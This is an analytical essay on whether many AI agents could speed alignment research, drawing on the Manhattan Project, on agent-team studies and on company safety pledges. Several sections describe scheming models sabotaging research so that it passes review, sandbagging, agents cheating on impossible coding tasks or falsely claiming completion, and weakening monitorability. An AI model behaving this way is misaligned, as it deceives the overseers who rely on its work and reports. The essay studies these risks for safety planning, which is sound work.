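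Wu and colleagues tested teams of up to 32 agents and found that each agent processed the least text in teams of around eight. That doesn't necessarily make eight the best team size. Total processing kept rising with every agent they added, and agents in teams of eight may have processed less text just because they each had less to do.

In other tests, performance or efficiency fell when agents had to combine what they knew. *Silo-Bench* (2026) spreads information among several agents and compares them with one agent that has all of it. Pairs performed 15 to 49% worse than the single agent, and teams of 50 performed 80 to 100% worse on the harder tasks. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), going from 10 agents to 20 increased the total work that most models completed but made them less efficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency fell from 99.8% to 73.2%.

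The most recent evidence, from Lyu and colleagues, suggests that teams help better models less. They asked agents to build whole programs and scored them with hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, letting an agent delegate to others raised the score by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. On 16 hard tasks, the gain averaged 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.8 points with the later GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before stopping. With the older model, a single agent achieved 6.7 points of the 8.8-point gain when given one sentence telling it to study the original program's behaviour first. Much of the team's advantage apparently came from more checking.

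Their clearest example of a coordination failure involves Lua, a programming language. One agent wrote the core of a program that runs Lua code and assigned each of nine libraries to another agent. The team failed 76 tests that a single agent passed. Of those, 69 needed a part of the core that two of the libraries depended on but no agent had provided. Los Alamos handled such gaps with committees drawn from several divisions. A team of agents also needs someone responsible for making the parts of its work fit together.

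Speed is a better reason to use many agents. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Toby Ord found that four agents working in parallel needed about twice as much total processing as one agent to reach the same result, so they could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is worth only as much as giving one agent three to five times as much processing. If that held for larger teams, a hundred times as many agents would be worth 9 to 25 times as much processing. A company with money and very little time might accept that inefficiency.

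Naam (2026) is more sceptical, arguing in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mainly help with speed, and that on harder problems their benefit shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. The essay's introduction mentions at least one possible counterexample, OpenAI's solution of the Navier-Stokes problem (a famous question about how fluids move), which many people credit to a large swarm of agents. But mathematics suits swarms unusually well, since one correct proof is enough and others can check it.

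### The part that stays slow

Adding agents cannot speed up some work. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates research as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on have finished. If only three steps are ready, a fourth agent has nothing to do. Other steps have to wait for a person.

Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole project. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl described it in 1967 for machines with several processors. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the project as a whole becomes faster by a factor of

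1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose 10% of a project must happen at human speed. Even if the other 90% took no time, the project could go only ten times faster. If agents do the 90% fifty times faster, the project goes about 8.5 times faster. A twelve-month project would then take six weeks, with about five of them spent on the human-speed work. Doubling the agents' speed would raise the overall speedup only to 9.2 times, while halving the time that people need would raise it to 14.7 times.

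*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to AI agents and treats human judgement about unfamiliar problems as the slow part. It also mentions the usual reply, Gustafson's law, which is that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the same ones sooner. A safety team could likewise use extra agents to test its methods on many more models and situations, which would be valuable even if the hardest decisions took as long as before.

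Any estimate of how much alignment research has to stay at human speed is a guess. In March, Africa (2026), *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, expected that AI would soon do nearly all the routine technical work, and that the hard part would be turning vague worries into precise questions, such as defining deception clearly enough to test for it. Three of the five research agendas Africa considered had explicitly not found the right questions. Africa expected AI to make such work perhaps twice as productive within 18 months. Models have improved a lot since then, so the estimate may already be too low. If such work is the slow 10% in the example, even doubling its productivity would help more than any further increase in the agents' speed.

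A 2025 forum essay, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes two models of how human and AI research combine. In the additive model, their outputs add up, so work that people do today will hardly matter once agents produce a hundred times as much. In the multiplicative model, people direct the agents, so a team that understands its subject twice as well gets twice as much out of every agent. One commenter doubted that directing research would be the bottleneck for long, and expected the inability to use the strongest models safely to matter more. Each could be the main limit at a different stage of a surge. The multiplicative model seems closer to Anthropic's experience in April, when its researchers' choice of starting suggestions made a large difference to what nine agents achieved.

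### When many workers make the same mistake

Copying a good researcher a thousand times also copies that researcher's mistakes. Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters when people average several judgements. If each of *n* judgements has an error with variance *v*, and every pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average is

*v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) / *n*

If the errors were independent, *ρ* would be zero and the variance would be *v*/*n*. The *n* correlated judgements are therefore as informative as a smaller number of independent ones:

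*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With an illustrative correlation (*ρ*) of 0.1, 1,000 agents count as about ten independent ones. The first ten agents already count as about five, so the other 990 only roughly double the information. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a study of AI judges, points out that the equivalent number of independent judges can never exceed 1/*ρ*, however many judges there are.

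Measured correlations are often much higher than 0.1. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Five models that looked for cryptographic software in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had a correlation of about 0.52. The last column applies the formula to these figures:

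| Judges | Correlation | Count as |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents (illustration) | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Three human forecasters | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Five models classifying software | 0.52 | 1.6 |
| Three models forecasting | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Those three forecasting models came from different companies, so getting a second opinion from another company's model may not help much. Newer models are not necessarily more independent than these old ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more often they gave the same wrong answer.

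Discussion can make agents more alike. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) describes experiments in which up to 30 copies of a small model answered difficult questions, saw one another's answers and tried again. On a set of multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents gave hardly more variety than one. On mathematical word problems, debating agents gave the equivalent of about 1.8 different answers, compared with about six for agents that revised their answers without seeing the others'. Debate improved individual answers, but agents improved about as much when they saw answers to other questions instead, so most of the benefit came from thinking again. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports another experiment, in which agents came to agree on a choice between two meaningless options.

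Mixing models from three families increased the variety in Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams more effectively than anything else they tried. But variety can lower a team's performance if it means using weaker models. When Kim and colleagues put models of mixed ability under one coordinator, the teams scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made only of the strong model. A safety team could have each agent give its answer before seeing the others' judgements, and still let the agents share experimental results. Sharing results seems to have helped Anthropic's agents.

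The formula is only a rough guide for searches, where one success may be enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Asking all of them would therefore have helped a lot if someone could recognize the correct answer, but asking the best model would have been better than relying on a vote.

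The same applies to alignment. If a test can reliably identify a good training method, a company should let many agents look for one, even if most of them try similar things. But if a thousand copies of a model agree that its successor is safe, their agreement adds little to the opinion of the first few, and even less if they might be dishonest.

### Experiments need computing power

Agents can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but they can't make the chips finish a training run any faster. Whether this limits research depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to AI research. A company can largely make up for scarce computing with more thinking if *σ* is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other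 if *σ* is below 1.

Suppose labour and computing matter equally at the start, and a company then increases its labour a hundredfold without adding computing for experiments. Under the standard formula, research output rises about 30-fold if *σ* is 2, tenfold if it is 1, and only twofold if it is 0.5. In the last case, even an unlimited number of agents could at most double output.

Some evidence points towards the lower values. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that computing power for experiments could strongly complement research labour and so hold back AI progress, though it leaves this limit out of its model. Naam reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. A shortage of chips could explain the gap, but so could agents mostly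 doing other things or people being slow to choose the next experiment. Google DeepMind researchers quoted by Clark expect AI scientists in general to run short of physical resources and tests before they run short of promising ideas.

The two main replies are that better researchers waste fewer experiments and that not every experiment has to be large. The best model in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests needed less chip time than the human experts, which has the same effect as giving a team more chips. Africa reports that Anthropic's researchers might run ten experiments on weak models instead of one expensive one on a big model. The ten can run at the same time, which suits a large team of agents.

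A company can discard bad ideas by testing them on small models, which takes little computing power, but it has to keep some computing power for testing the remaining ideas on the model it wants to make safe. The August methods that Anthropic's researchers tested on larger models still helped, but the April method they tried on a production model made no clear difference.

The agents also run on chips, so each additional one may take computing power away from the experiments it is supposed to plan, whereas the physicists at Los Alamos used up no uranium when they planned theirs. Beyond some point, a safety team with a fixed allocation would learn more by stopping some of its agents and using their chips for the remaining agents' experiments. Some questions, such as whether a dangerous behaviour appears only at the highest level of ability, also require the largest model. To study them, the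 safety team needs time on the same chips that its colleagues want for training the next model.

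## How can a few people check the work of many agents?

A safety team has to decide which of its agents' results to believe, however many chips it has. Groves and Oppenheimer had an easier version of this problem, because almost everyone who worked for them, even the Soviet spies, wanted a bomb design that worked. The agents in an alignment surge may have the faults they are studying, so an agent that tends to cheat on tests could also cheat in its research on cheating.

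### Honest mistakes and sabotage

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith separates two problems. Some research is hard to evaluate even when the worker is honest, and some workers deliberately mislead people or withhold effort. In the first case, an agent might write what appeals to a reviewer's biases without intending to deceive, or produce something too unfamiliar for the reviewer to judge.

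People who review a colleague's work also rely on what they know about the colleague. Carlsmith gives the example of a manager who checks an employee's code. The manager may catch accidental bugs but miss any the employee hid on purpose, and this is good enough if the manager has reason to trust the employee. People know much less about an AI model's motives, so they have to examine its work more thoroughly to be equally confident in it.

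The second problem is scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers to gain power. A schemer would design its sabotage to pass review, so reviewers would need a higher standard. Scientists who judge one another's work have seldom faced colleagues who wanted the field to fail. A schemer could also withhold its best ideas, which Carlsmith calls sandbagging, and reviewers can't detect that by looking for flaws in the work they receive.

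Carlsmith still thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. One reason is that the models of 2025 were probably not scheming, and the first models able to match the best human researchers may be built in much the same way. Another is that agents could run many experiments on the team's checking methods. For example, the team could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still mark. The result would be evidence about how far to trust the model on problems too hard for people to mark. Carlsmith even considers getting useful work from a scheming model, under tight restrictions and only where people can check the results robustly, but finds the idea frightening and would look for another plan first.

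Some of Carlsmith's worries are practical. A company could have a trustworthy automated researcher and still fail to give it enough time or computing power. Mistakes are also more serious in alignment than in capabilities research. If an agent's cheating spoils a capabilities experiment, the company can run it again, but it may not get a second chance after wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe.

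In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry more about agents that aren't scheming. They consider a programme in which people and agents study the next model together and then estimate the probability that it is scheming. They argue that this estimate could be convincing and badly wrong without anyone intending it. Training agents on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person rarely would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

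Agents are already unreliable when a task is too hard for them. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. Anyone who knows a task is impossible can easily tell that a report of success is false, but in real research nobody knows in advance which tasks are impossible.

Carlsmith takes comfort from science's record of progress, but Bowkis and colleagues credit much of that progress to later experiments that corrected bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and then Einstein's theory in 1905 changed their minds. If researchers discover a mistake only by releasing a dangerous model, the correction comes too late. Each view seems right about a different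 kind of work. Other researchers will probably notice the faults in a bad method for reducing flattery in current models when they try to use it, but a mistaken judgement that a much more powerful model is safe may go unnoticed until people depend on that model.

### Ninety-six results out of a thousand

Suppose a team has 12 researchers who can each spend four hours a day reading carefully, which makes 48 hours. A thousand agents each return one result a day, and each result takes half an hour to review. The researchers can read

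48 / 0.5 = 96

results a day, or 9.6% of the total. Reading everything would take 125 researchers. With 12, the pile of unread results grows by 904 a day and reaches 4,520 after five days. Half an hour may also be too short for a result with thousands of lines of code behind it. Anthropic expected something like this after its April experiment, suggesting that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

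The researchers could read a random sample of the results. This measures overall quality well because the agents can't predict which results people will choose. If 10% of the results are flawed, one day's sample will usually give an estimate between about 4 and 16%. But the sample has a 90% chance of missing a single dangerous flaw. An agent that repeats the same mistake every day is easier to catch. There is a 95% chance that at least one of its results will be sampled within 30 days, though that is a long wait in a six-month crunch time.

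Independent replication, in which a second agent repeats an experiment without seeing the first result, is better at catching coding errors and results that were due to luck. It roughly doubles the computing an experiment needs, so the team could use it only for important results. Replication can still miss errors, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Two agents can also measure the same thing correctly and then draw the same unjustified conclusion.

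Automated checks can cover every result with little effort, for example by rerunning the code or trying a method on data the agents have never seen. But they can find only the problems that somebody thought to look for, and the agents in April found flaws in their scoring that the researchers had not predicted. Anthropic concluded that automated researchers need evaluations they cannot tamper with, and that people should inspect the methods as well as the results. Even inspection may stop working if agents develop what Anthropic calls "alien science", ideas too strange for people to verify.

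The remaining option is to have other models review every result. Suppose 50 of the thousand results are flawed, and the reviewing model flags 80% of the flawed results and 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 40 flawed results and 95 sound ones, for a total of 135, which is more than the researchers can read. The table shows how many flawed results the researchers could expect to find if they recognized every flaw in the results they read. All the figures are invented.

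| How the researchers choose their 96 results | Flawed results found, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 5 |
| Only from the 135 that the model flagged | 28 |
| 76 that it flagged and 20 that it passed | 23 |

The last choice finds fewer flaws, but it lets the researchers see what the reviewing model misses. If they read only flagged results, they rely entirely on the model for the other 865, ten of which are flawed. If they read 20 of those 865 a day, they would come across a flawed one about every four days.

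An alignment team could learn faster how well its checks work by planting mistakes. Carlsmith suggests putting subtle errors into research, finding people who can't spot them unaided, and testing whether AI assistance helps. The same method would show how often a reviewing model catches a known error. That rate would probably overstate how well the model catches real errors, because the errors left in agents' work are the hardest to notice, if Bowkis and colleagues are right. Carlsmith also doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, even if they watched AI models debate it. Safety researchers might one day have the same difficulty evaluating agents' work.

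Using one advanced model to monitor another is already common. The monitor reads the agent's actions and the reasoning text the agent writes while planning them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026 the institute published a study of how oversight could get worse, based partly on 25 interviews with experts and introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

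By December the AI Security Institute had evidence from its own tests of new models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. A company that has tested its reviewing models on today's agents would therefore need to test them again on the agents it uses in a surge. It should also test agents in teams, because Anthropic has found that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

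Even combined, these methods don't give every result a careful human reading, so the researchers have to choose which results to read by importance. Most results matter only if somebody builds on them, and those can wait. The team should first read the results the company would rely on when deciding whether to release a model or give its agents more freedom.

### Could the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

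The designers of the atomic bomb also had a safety question that they could not settle by testing a bomb. At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, and that the reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how Oppenheimer took a train to Chicago to discuss it with Arthur Compton.

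The answer depended on whether the hot air would lose energy faster than fusion produced it. Physicists later called the ratio of the two the safety factor:

safety factor = rate of energy loss / rate of energy production

The reaction can spread only if this factor is below 1. Hans Bethe estimated that the first bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer believed they needed experiments to be sure. The Army tested the bomb in July 1945 without those measurements. Teller and two colleagues wrote a full report on the calculation in 1946, and physicists at Oak Ridge did not measure the reaction until the 1950s.

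Bethe was right. The measurements showed that fusion was even less likely than Teller and his coauthors had assumed in their report, partly because they had deliberately chosen pessimistic figures where they were unsure. Choosing pessimistic figures is a good habit for anyone assessing a risk they can't test.

The way the project made the decision is harder to defend. Ord gives the scientists credit for taking the danger seriously, but points out that secrecy ruled out any external review. They also wanted their country to have the bomb, which made them prone to motivated thinking. The same people who were working to the deadline also judged whether it was safe to meet it. Even good physicists could miscalculate badly. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with three times its predicted force, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing, when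 in fact it contributed more than the other. They had spent much longer on that calculation than Bethe and Teller had on theirs.

Ord suggests that, even while keeping the work secret, a red team could have looked for the strongest arguments against going ahead, and a separate group of physicists could have analysed the problem to see whether they reached the same answer for the same reasons. At Oak Ridge, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why their measurements mattered, so they had little reason to lean towards a reassuring answer. An AI company could similarly ask outside researchers to measure a model's behaviour without telling them which result would delay its release.

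### What would count as success?

The vaccine trials had outside monitors and an endpoint, chosen in advance, that everyone could count. The equivalent for alignment would be how often a model does serious harm when it has the power to, but nobody can run that trial safely. Bowkis and colleagues explain that researchers therefore have to use proxies, such as tests of honesty, signals from inside the model and experiments on weaker models, and judge what these imply about the risk of serious harm. Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and relies on benchmarks and automated audits such as Petri. An audit score is more like the antibody level in a volunteer's blood than a count of people who fell ill. It is useful if it predicts serious harm, but somebody has to show that it does.

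A team could still choose a substitute endpoint in advance. Before training a model, it could write down which audits the model must pass and with what score, and keep the test situations away from the agents doing the research. This would stop people from lowering the standard once they had seen the results, but it would not show whether the model behaved well only because it recognized a test.

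The team could also measure how well its checks work by having one group train a model to have a hidden fault and another group try to find it. Carlsmith cites a 2025 study that did this with hidden objectives. Because the first group knows what the fault is, the team can tell whether the second group found it. However, a deliberate fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

Prediction would be a third kind of endpoint. Researchers could record how often they expect the next model to deceive users in certain situations, then compare those forecasts with what it does. Accurate forecasts over several generations would suggest that the researchers understand how behaviour changes as models improve. But a scheming model could behave as predicted until it had a good opportunity to act, so this endpoint is most useful when there is separate evidence against scheming.

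A team would probably use all of these and then have to combine them, which Bowkis and colleagues consider one of the hardest steps. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2<sup>5</sup> = 0.032%

or about one in 3,000. Now suppose that all five assume the model can't tell a test from real use, that there is a 10% chance this is wrong, and that every test fails if it is. The chance that all five miss the danger is then at least 10%, about 300 times higher, although each test taken alone is as good as before. Like another vaccine aimed at the spike protein, a sixth test with the same assumption would hardly help. Halving the chance that the assumption is wrong would cut the risk roughly in half.

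## Who starts the surge, who pays for it, and who can stop it?

A safety team can plan its research and checks well and still never get the chips to carry them out. The physicists who first worked on the American bomb were in a similar position for about two years. By the time some of them had doubts about the project, it had grown too large for them to stop.

### The report that Briggs filed away

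In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might be used to make extremely powerful bombs. Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of resources. For two years the American programme overlooked that a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, because with slow ones it would fizzle.

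British physicists had worked this out, and in 1941 they sent the Americans a report from their MAUD Committee concluding that a bomb was practical. When they heard nothing back, Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why. He learned that Briggs had filed the report away without showing it to the scientists. Oliphant told Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men pressed for action in Washington. Ord puts the delay at three years, though Roosevelt approved a much larger effort that October, a little over two years after Einstein's letter. Heavy spending began only in 1942, under Groves.

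Briggs does not deserve all the blame. That autumn, Arthur Compton asked the engineers on a review committee how long a bomb would take and what it would cost, and they refused to guess. Compton suggested three to five years and some hundreds of millions of dollars, and nobody objected. His time estimate was about right, but his cost estimate was several times too low. Also, most of the people telling officials that the work was urgent were physicists who wanted money for it. A safety team that asks for half of a company's agents will have the same difficulty, because its evidence will be uncertain and its managers will know that it wants the chips the agents run on.

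### Will companies redirect their agents?

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra imagined a company whose AI systems could do the work of 100,000 very capable people, and guessed that perhaps only 100 of them would work on safety. Competition would push the company to stay ahead, and its safety plan would contain no figure for how to divide the labour.

Such a company could truthfully announce that it was doing more safety research than ever. Suppose it starts with 1,000 researchers, 60 of them in safety, then adds 99,000 agents and assigns 40 to safety. The safety staff grows to 100, but its share of the labour falls from 6% to 0.1% without anyone cutting the team.

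Wiblin suggested that a company might also debate the change until it was too late. Cotra agreed that any plan that needs a large corporation to change course suddenly is in trouble. Cotra would prefer that companies raise the safety share on a schedule as their models improve, so that the final jump is small, and would also like them to report separately how they divide human labour, AI labour and the work of fine-tuning models.

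Anthropic has started to publish something similar. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The estimate covers one week at one company and measures computing rather than labour, but it gives a starting point. If Anthropic wanted to reach 50% (an invented target) and added four percentage points a month, it would need 11 months. If it started when a twelve-month crunch time began, it would have one month at the full share, so a gradual schedule works only if the company starts well before crunch time.

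The Manhattan Project shows that a sudden jump in resources is possible, but its money came from a government that was already spending far more on the war. A company has to take the chips for an alignment surge from its products or its next model, or find somebody else to pay.

Charities could pay for some of the surge. In an interview, Cotra said a funder such as Coefficient Giving might hold billions of dollars in reserve to spend on AI labour during crunch time. But the leading company might keep its best models for itself, or charge more than a charity could afford, since it could use the same chips to train a better model. Cotra suggested a funder could hedge against high prices by owning chips, or shares in the companies that make them. The funder would also need to decide faster. At the time of the interview, a grant usually began with a fairly junior employee and passed through two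 to four layers of approval, which would not suit a billion-dollar decision.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work over four years.

OpenAI disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members, less than a year later. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike, who resigned the month the team was disbanded, wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to a *New Yorker* investigation summarized by Tech Brew, the team got only 1 to 2%, on the oldest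 hardware. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Altman later described the pledge as covering safety work across the whole company.

The pledge's wording made it hard to show that OpenAI had broken it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it would get 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI could give the team 1–2% in its first year and still be keeping its promise. A useful pledge would need a figure for each quarter and somebody outside the team's chain of command to check that the team received that amount.

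The team also depended heavily on Sutskever, who Kahn's sources said was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for its chips. Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Altman returned after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever never came back to work. Most of the sources said the chip shortage then got worse, although one said it had existed from the start. Oliphant had been luckier, because Lawrence remained influential in Washington.

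ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, a record from a service that tracks companies' policies, shows that the 20% figure was still on an OpenAI safety page in May 2026, after the team had been disbanded. The page did not explain how OpenAI measured the share, what period it covered or who verified it.

Newer commitments rely more on disclosure and outside checks. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. However, it has not promised to keep the share at the 6% it measured. On 29 September 2026, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Those three companies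 are also planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Outside evaluators are useful only if they can report what they find. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, the company could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. Readers can therefore learn whether important evidence is missing, but they cannot judge that evidence themselves.

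### What counts as safety work?

Setting aside a fixed share for safety also requires defining safety research. Wiblin suggested that a law or a contract between companies could reserve half of all computing for safety. Cotra thought that a contract might break competition law, and that a law would be hard to write and enforce. Auditors would have to ask every team leader what the team was working on and judge whether it was safety research. Governments don't have enough people with the technical knowledge to do this.

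Leike's goal is a model that people can trust to do alignment research, but training a model to design better alignment experiments would probably make it better at designing other experiments too. A company and its rivals could therefore disagree in good faith about whether this training is safety work or capabilities work.

In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) count doubtful cases as capabilities work, because a company that has to limit such work has a reason to relabel it. They exclude activities that use little computing. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work, partly because they think companies should be able to use the remaining chips for safety. Even under their narrower rule, the safety research most likely to be counted as capabilities work, and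 therefore limited, is the kind that resembles ordinary machine learning, which agents do best.

Once there is a definition, somebody has to check the figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the reports. Companies would then limit capabilities research to a fixed share of that computing power. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic auditing method, but they think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs such reports, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

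### A safety team inside an AI company

The groups at Los Alamos competed for machinists and housing, but they all wanted a working bomb. When Oppenheimer moved people from the plutonium gun design to implosion, he changed the method but not the goal. An AI company's safety team competes for chips with the colleagues whose work creates the danger, and it may have to ask them to stop that work.

The 2023 essay *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* discusses the plan that Cotra describes, in which weaker AI helps to align stronger AI. The essay argues that the plan has a third, usually unstated step. The company must actually use its safety techniques every time, and somebody must ask before each increase in ability whether the next model is safe to run. If it would be too dangerous, the company must pause, and an indefinite pause has to be a real possibility.

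The essay gives several reasons to expect trouble:

- Careful work is slow and annoying, so employees who do not believe in the danger will look for ways around the rules. Some rules really are useless, which makes it harder to defend the good ones.
- The signs that it is time to pause may be subtle, and people are bad at noticing things that would force them to abandon a major plan.
- Managers have to give idle staff something to do. If they don't, people may carry on improving the model unsupervised or worry about losing their jobs.
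- Researchers who disagree with a pause can take what they know to a less careful company.

Other industries have become safer, but slowly. The essay cites a hospital group in Iowa that reported far fewer serious accidents after spending eight years changing its management and culture, though the essay's author isn't sure whether to believe the figures. Someone who had worked in a biological laboratory said that staff in such labs did as little safety work as they could get away with, and managers argued for the lowest safety category. The author advises small companies to stay small until they have a good safety culture. That advice came too late for today's leading companies, and a surge goes against it.

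Agents change some of this because they don't worry about being laid off or leave for a competitor, and a company can give them new work at once. But Anthropic's agents looked for ways around the rules of their experiments, much as the essay expects sceptical employees to do. The people who decide what the agents do also still have careers and shares in the company. A surge could make a pause easier for them if the company planned the two together, because the capabilities staff could do safety research during the pause.

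### Why the bomb project continued

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team in 1944 because he feared a German bomb. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up trying to build one, and he asked to leave. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project for reasons of conscience.

Rotblat later wrote that many who stayed were curious to see whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some, he wrote, believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. None of these reasons depended on Germany, which surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before Los Alamos tested its bomb.

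Szilard, who had helped start the programme, also tried to restrain it. In July 1945 he and about 70 other scientists signed a petition asking the president not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the surrender terms and still refused them. The petition had no effect on the decision. In 1939 Szilard had needed only to get the president's attention, but by 1945 the Army had spent nearly $2 billion on the bomb and was preparing to use it.

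A safety surge could gain the same kind of momentum. If a company assembles thousands of agents because a rival seems about to build something dangerous, it should decide at the start what evidence would lead it to end the programme or change its purpose. By the time that evidence arrives, many people will have other reasons to continue.

### Were the Allies really in a race?

German chemists had discovered fission, and Germany had a secret nuclear project by the spring of 1939, so Szilard's fear was reasonable. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full bomb programme. Its experts expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. Groves took charge of the American project in September 1942. By Ord's figures, the United States spent about 99% of the money after the German decision.

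Critics of the Manhattan Project conclude that its main effect was to bring about nuclear weapons sooner, perhaps by years. Without the fear of Hitler, Congress might never have paid for it, and Soviet physicists would have had no American design to copy. The argument is strong on what Germany was actually doing, but weaker as a criticism of decisions made in 1942, when the Allies could not tell what the German project was doing and would have risked a great deal by guessing wrong.

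The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range nuclear missiles within a few years, and many analysts feared a surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, recalled that a new estimate in 1961 put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about 40. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came. These cases show that rivals often misjudge one another, but not that races are usually imaginary.

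Leading AI companies are clearly competing, since they release comparable models within months of one another, but they can't see how fast their rivals are moving internally. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. That precaution is sensible, but it also makes it harder for those developers to judge Anthropic's pace, and a worried company may assume the worst. Verified reports on computing would help here too, because a company could show that it had slowed down without revealing how its models work.

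### Stopping when nobody wants to stop first

Far more people in AI have asked for a way to slow down than did at Los Alamos. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, has 1,171 signers from leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They also explain why no company or country wants to slow down alone. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, point out that the companies could in theory slow down at any time. Competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump stand in the way.

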